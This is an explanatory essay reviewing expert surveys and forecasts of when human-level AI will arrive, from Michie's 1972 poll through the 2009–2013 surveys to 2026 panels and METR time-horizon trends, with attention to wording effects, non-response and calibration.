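The 1972 survey of computer scientists is the best evidence of what ordinary researchers thought in the early years. Michie (1973) published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* and noted that such forecasts had no objective basis, so he could only record opinions. Grace (2015) points out in *Michie and overoptimism* that the median answer was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys.

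The question seems to have offered only five options, with none between twenty and fifty years, so some people who expected it to take thirty-five years may have chosen fifty. Even so, about three quarters of the respondents expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. Grace counts 63 answers, more than five times the number of other pre-1980 predictions then in the database. Under Armstrong's rules, a whole survey counted as one prediction, so those answers together had no more weight than one person's remark.

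Muehlhauser's review of early optimism is consistent with the survey. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Some of the first researchers believed a program that could play great chess would reveal the principles behind all intelligent behaviour, and many expected to learn fairly quickly how people think. But most early AI publications didn't say how fast the field would move, and Muehlhauser notes that sceptics had less reason than optimists to write about it. J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist and computer scientist, was unusually open about the uncertainty. In 1960 he described a study for the US Air Force which forecast that machines wouldn't do much military thinking on their own until 1980. He allowed that people and computers might usefully cooperate for ten years or 500 before machines reached that point.

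After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect within decades. The search behind the database found only three individual predictions between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz, all based on extrapolating computing power. The search may have missed others, but it should have found more than three if researchers had constantly been promising human-level AI in twenty years.

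### Dismissing a forecast for the 2030s

The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away, which someone in 2012 could have made in reply to a forecast for the 2030s, was largely wrong as a description of past forecasts. Michie's respondents gave a median of fifty years, and about two thirds of the predictions in the database fell outside the 16-to-25-year range.

Even if forecasters had always said human-level AI was twenty years away, that would have been only weak evidence against them. The pattern is suspicious because people who learn from events should change their estimates, but AI Impacts notes that reasonable beliefs can also produce it. If human-level AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year, it has a 50 percent chance of arriving within twenty years, and this is still true after ten or forty years without success.

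In practice nobody knows the yearly chance, and every year without success is a reason to lower it. A simple way to do this is Laplace's rule of succession. If an event has not happened in *n* years and nothing else is known about it, its probability of happening in the next *m* years is

P = m / (n + m + 1)

Fifty-six years passed between the Dartmouth meeting and 2012, and another 27 run to the end of 2039. The rule gives a probability of 27/84, or 32 percent, for human-level AI by then, and reaches 50 percent in 2069. It treats all years alike. Accounting for the growth in computing power and in the number of researchers would raise the figure, while starting the count before 1956 would lower it.

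The failures up to 2012 were therefore a good reason to doubt anyone who, like Legg, was nearly certain of human-level AI by the end of the 2030s. They were not enough to dismiss the date, because a chance of about one in three is high for such an important event. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that people should be much more uncertain about any date for AI. Greater uncertainty makes both earlier and later dates more plausible, so it doesn't support sceptics who are sure that AI is a century away.

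A better response in 2012 would have been to ask for the forecaster's reasons, because there is nothing to check in a date based on a feeling. Moravec's calculation, by contrast, had steps that a critic could check separately, and some of them turned out to be right.

Forecasts for the 2030s cannot yet be checked in late 2026, but researchers have not kept predicting that AI is the same number of years away. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A year earlier, answers to the same question had put that date at 2060, so the time until that date fell from 38 years to 24.

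## Expert surveys of 2009 to 2013

Surveys partly avoid the bias towards early dates in published predictions, because they also reach people who would never have volunteered a prediction. Researchers ran four surveys between 2009 and 2013 that asked for probabilities as well as dates. In each survey, the median respondent gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by a year in the 2020s and a 50 percent chance by a year between 2035 and 2050. Three of the four 10 percent dates have passed.

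### Wording and results

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports a survey of 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Washington in March 2009. The respondents estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, do third-grade schoolwork, do research worthy of a Nobel Prize, and surpass human ability. For the Turing test, the median dates were 2020 for a 10 percent chance, 2040 for a best guess and 2075 for a 90 percent chance. The median best guess was 2030 for the schoolwork and 2045 for the Nobel research.

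Respondents disagreed about the order of these milestones. One thought Nobel-quality research would come before the Turing test, because a machine that poses as a person also has to fake human irrationality and emotion. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, some respondents asked which Turing test was meant. The interviewers told them to think of an hour-long conversation, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute test.

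*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that most respondents thought $100 billion a year of extra funding would make little difference. Many believed that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several thought so much money would slow the field down. This judgement now looks wrong, because companies' spending on chips accounts for much of the progress since 2012.

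In January 2011 the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, held a workshop on machine intelligence. Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, collected 35 forms there, a response rate of about 41 percent. They asked when a machine would be able to replace people in virtually all mental tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The median dates were 2028 for a 10 percent chance, 2050 for a 50 percent chance and 2150 for a 90 percent chance. Respondents also gave Watson a median 64.5 percent chance of winning its *Jeopardy!* match, which it won a month later. Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey an informal poll of a self-selected group.

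In his interviews of 2011 and 2012, Alexander Kruel used a lower standard, a machine roughly as good as people, "or better, perhaps unevenly", at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He interviewed 37 people, including Hector Levesque, who proposed the Winograd sentences, and John Tromp, who had bet against Go programs, according to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*. Only 20 of the 37 gave all three dates, and AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports their medians as 2025, 2035 and 2070.

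Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe the largest of the four surveys in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. Between November 2012 and May 2013, they polled four groups about "high-level machine intelligence", which could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

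| Survey | Full answers | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford workshop, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all mental tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel's interviews, 2011–12 | 20 | Match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Four groups, 2012–13 | 170 | Do most professions as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

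The order of the dates partly follows how demanding the definitions were. Kruel's standard, which allowed uneven ability in four subjects, has the earliest 50 percent date, and the Oxford workshop's, which covered nearly all mental work, has the latest. But the surveys also had different respondents, so the table can't show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

### The 100 most-cited researchers and the conference groups

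The combined 2040 from the last survey became the best-known result of the period. It depends heavily on one of the four groups.

| Group | Replies | Response rate | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 | 49% | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two linked AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 10% | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
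| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 | 29% | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 | 31% | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The AGI group supplied 42 percent of the replies, and its median 50 percent date is the same as the combined one. The other three groups' medians are eight to ten years later. Averaging the four medians, which counts each group equally, gives 2047.

As with the published predictions by AGI researchers, the early date could reflect a selection of optimists, better knowledge of the subject, or both. The most-cited authors provide a useful comparison because Müller and Bostrom chose them by their citations, whatever they thought of general AI. They gave an even chance by 2050, ten years after the AGI group and close to the philosophy conference, whose members were often critical of claims of easy progress. (AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most-cited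 authors, but those are the combined figures.)

The two groups differed more about what would follow human-level AI. The median AGI respondent saw a 90 percent chance that, within thirty years of machines being able to work in most professions, there would be machines that greatly surpassed every human, while the median most-cited author put the chance at 50 percent. Nearly half of the AGI group thought that simulating a whole brain might contribute most to reaching human level, but none of the most-cited authors did.

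The 29 eminent researchers who replied in 2013 thus did not generally dismiss human-level AI by mid-century. Their median date of 2050 for an even chance means that at least 15 of them gave that year or an earlier one. Another 71 did not reply, so the share of the whole group expecting an even chance by 2050 could be anywhere from about 15 percent, if all 71 would have given later dates, to about 86 percent, if they would all have given earlier ones.

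Some people did not respond because they objected to the question. Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that talk of imminent superintelligence ignored the failure of all work in AI. Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 28 people who had not replied, to check whether their absence had skewed the results, and three answered. Two gave earlier dates than their group, and the third gave a date later than the group's median but earlier than its average. These replies don't suggest that non-respondents expected AI later, but three are far too few to settle the matter, and people who ignored two reminders and a personal letter may well be the strongest sceptics.

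According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, declined to take part in a later AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed the viewpoint of people worried about human extinction.

### Disagreement and wording

The medians also don't show how much the respondents disagreed. In the Oxford workshop, the middle half of the dates given for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI ran from 2040 to 2080, and the latest was 3050. Two respondents thought human-level AI was impossible. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the mean date for a 50 percent chance was 2081, four decades after the median, because a few people chose very distant years.

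Another reason their 90 percent date of 2075 is too early is that they calculated it without the 28 people, or 16.5 percent, who answered "never" to that question. If "never" counts as later than any year, the median is at about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers rather than the 50th. Only seven people answered "never" for the 50 percent date, so including them would hardly change that median.

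Some answers were also hard to reconcile. About 30 people ticked a box stating that no method would ever contribute to high-level machine intelligence, yet most of them must also have given a year for its arrival. They may have read the box differently than Müller and Bostrom intended, or answered quickly.

The definition was also ambiguous. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have said whether "most human professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do. Many common jobs, such as nursing, cooking and building, require a capable body, so a respondent who thought only of office work was predicting a considerably easier milestone.

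Other surveys suggest how much the sample and wording can matter. At a meeting in 2006 for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth project, organisers asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 people, 41 percent said more than fifty years and 41 percent said never. Most of the academics there did not work on AGI, and "every aspect" is a very high standard. By contrast, nearly half of 60 people at an AGI conference in August 2011 expected AGI before 2030, according to *Timeline of AI timelines*. Robin Hanson's informal survey asked about past progress instead, and the answers implied a wait of centuries.

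In 2016, AI Impacts tested the effect of wording by putting two versions of the question to one sample of machine-learning researchers. One version asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2061. The other asked about several particular occupations first, then asked when machines could do all occupations better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2138. Scott Alexander argues in *Through a Glass Darkly* that many respondents had never formed a view on human-level AI and made one up on the spot, so small changes of wording had large effects. If that was also true in 2012, a date of 2040 is weaker evidence of what experts knew than the number of experts suggests.

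### The 10 percent dates

The median respondent in 2012–13 gave a 10 percent chance that high-level machine intelligence, meaning a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person, would exist by 2022. No such machine existed by the end of that year, though OpenAI released ChatGPT in November.

The forecast gave that outcome a 90 percent chance, so the outcome is very weak evidence against it. A sceptic who had put the chance of arrival at 1 percent gave the outcome a 99 percent chance, so the evidence favours the sceptic over the survey by only 1.1 to one. Compared with an optimist who had given even odds, the evidence favours the survey, but by only 1.8 to one.

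Adding the other surveys helps little in judging the forecasts, because the respondents were all predicting more or less the same event. If 170 people give human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2022, there is still only one outcome to check their forecasts against.

There is a stronger case that the Turing test milestone in the 2009 survey has been reached. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version in 2025, after the 10 percent date of 2020 and well before the best guess of 2040. But the interviewers had specified an hour's conversation because five minutes seemed too easy. Kruel's 10 percent date of 2025 is also harder to grade than Müller and Bostrom's 2022, because by 2025 models could already outperform most people on many written tests of mathematics and programming. Whether that makes them "roughly as good as humans" at science and engineering depends on whether the standard is passing tests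 or doing the job.

The missed date should still have changed a respondent's later ones. Take someone who gave 10 percent by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075, and suppose the probability rises evenly between those years. By the end of 2026 the forecast has used up about 19 percent. The rest has to be scaled up to make 100 percent again, so

chance by 2040 = (50 − 19) / (100 − 19) = 38 percent

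The new even-odds date is about 2048. This is only an illustration, since the three medians need not belong to any one person, and it assumes that all the respondent learned after 2013 was that human-level AI had not arrived. Respondents had also seen language models appear, which would move the date earlier.

### Forecasts from 2024 to 2026

Other groups have answered similar questions more recently. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people who have predicted well on many kinds of question. AI Impacts repeats its survey of published researchers, most recently in December 2024. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, anyone can predict when an AI will pass a stated set of tests.

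| Forecasters | Asked | What must exist | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | April–May 2026 | A system better than a top professional at nearly all work in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Published researchers | December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Published researchers | December 2024 | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 |
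| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | An AI that passes a Turing test and a school-leaving exam, resolves ambiguous sentences and plays a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, harder question | July 2026 | An AI that passes a Turing test, answers expert questions, programs and assembles a model | October 2032 |

The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave the same date, 2050, as the most-cited authors did in 2013, but for a much harder goal. Under the panel's definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Müller and Bostrom's earlier definition required only that a system perform as well as a typical person in most professions. Experts have therefore probably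 become more optimistic, although the older definition may have included physical jobs, which the panel's leaves out.

The panel's date also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought there was an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that it had arrived. The overall probability therefore reaches 50 percent when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5 percent. The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so linear interpolation puts the overall 50 percent date at about 2057.

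AI Impacts' survey shows the change more clearly because it has kept the same wording between rounds. The forecast date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2042 in the latest round, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. Wording still affects the answers, which differ by 56 years between the two versions of the question. Only 10 percent of the 19,874 researchers invited responded, and the analysis used 1,580 of them. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts drew its sample.

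The same series gives reason to be cautious about researchers' dates. In 2016 they expected AI to write a good high-school history essay by 2023, which was almost exactly right. In 2022 a new sample expected it by 2025, but ChatGPT did it about three months after the survey. Alexander suggests that people tend to give a task that sounds moderately hard the same number of years whenever they are asked, in which case an accurate date may be a coincidence.

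The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, models in detail a narrower event, the point at which a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, moved the project's dates slightly earlier. An AI could pass that point while still unable to do most other professions, so these dates should come before those for human-level AI in Müller and Bostrom's sense. Alexander's definition is closer to theirs. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but expects businesses to take years more to use it that way.

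The people closest to the technology still give the earliest dates. For *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) surveyed American adults and staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Of the staff, 91 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 percent of the public. In 2009, even AGI enthusiasts gave a median best guess of 2045 for a similar milestone. Anthropic's staff may be more optimistic because they see new models before others do, or because optimists are more likely to choose to work there. The same two explanations apply to the AGI conferences.

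Experts disagree as much as they did in 2012. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave about 81 percent and another quarter about 30 percent. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in all the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

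### METR's task lengths and the date of 2040

By late 2026 a general language model can write and test a program, search for information and work on a problem for hours without help. The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a range of software tasks and runs models on the same tasks. It then estimates the human working time of the tasks that each model completes half the time, and calls this the model's 50 percent time horizon.

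METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which cut the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026 it estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

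A 50 percent success rate is too low for most jobs. At 80 percent, the same model's horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The two figures allow a rough estimate for higher standards. METR fits a curve of the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* the 50 percent horizon and *b* a constant that sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With *h* at 16 hours, an 80 percent chance at 3.1 hours requires *b* to be about 0.84. The chance of success then reaches 95 percent only for tasks of about half an hour, and 99 percent for tasks of about four minutes. These last two figures are extrapolations, but they illustrate the same reliability problem that delayed driverless cars.

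The horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and more recently about every four months, according to several estimates from 2026. A person works roughly 2,000 hours a year, which is seven doublings from 16 hours. Counting from March 2026, when METR tested the model, a year-long software project would come within the 50 percent horizon in mid-2028 if the horizon doubles every four months, and in spring 2030 if it doubles every seven.

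If that happened, and if skill at software carried over to other work, the 2040 forecast would probably be too late. Both conditions are uncertain. METR's tasks have clear goals and results that can be scored, whereas the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI researchers must manage ambiguous goals and may wait a long time to learn whether an idea worked. The measure doesn't cover physical jobs. The trend could also slow if companies run short of chips or money.

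Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 percent of 103 researchers told the website Cybernews in October 2026 that AGI already existed, while 52.4 percent of the sample thought that reaching it would take a fundamental discovery. The survey defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Müller and Bostrom's definition requires a system to be able to do most people's jobs from start to finish, which a model that meets the survey's definition may be unable to do.

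The systems of 2026 make an early arrival of human-level AI look more likely than it did in 2013, because few people then expected one program to write software, explain jokes and solve unfamiliar puzzles by 2026. But they neither confirm nor refute the forecast, which gave an even chance of arrival by 2040 and a 10 percent chance that it would take until after 2075. The forecast could still have been reasonable if human-level AI arrives in 2032 or has not arrived by 2045.

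The pace of future progress depends heavily on whether AI speeds up its own development. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. They estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave 20 percent and the median superforecaster 8 percent. When the superforecasters were told to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, their median estimate rose to only 18 percent.
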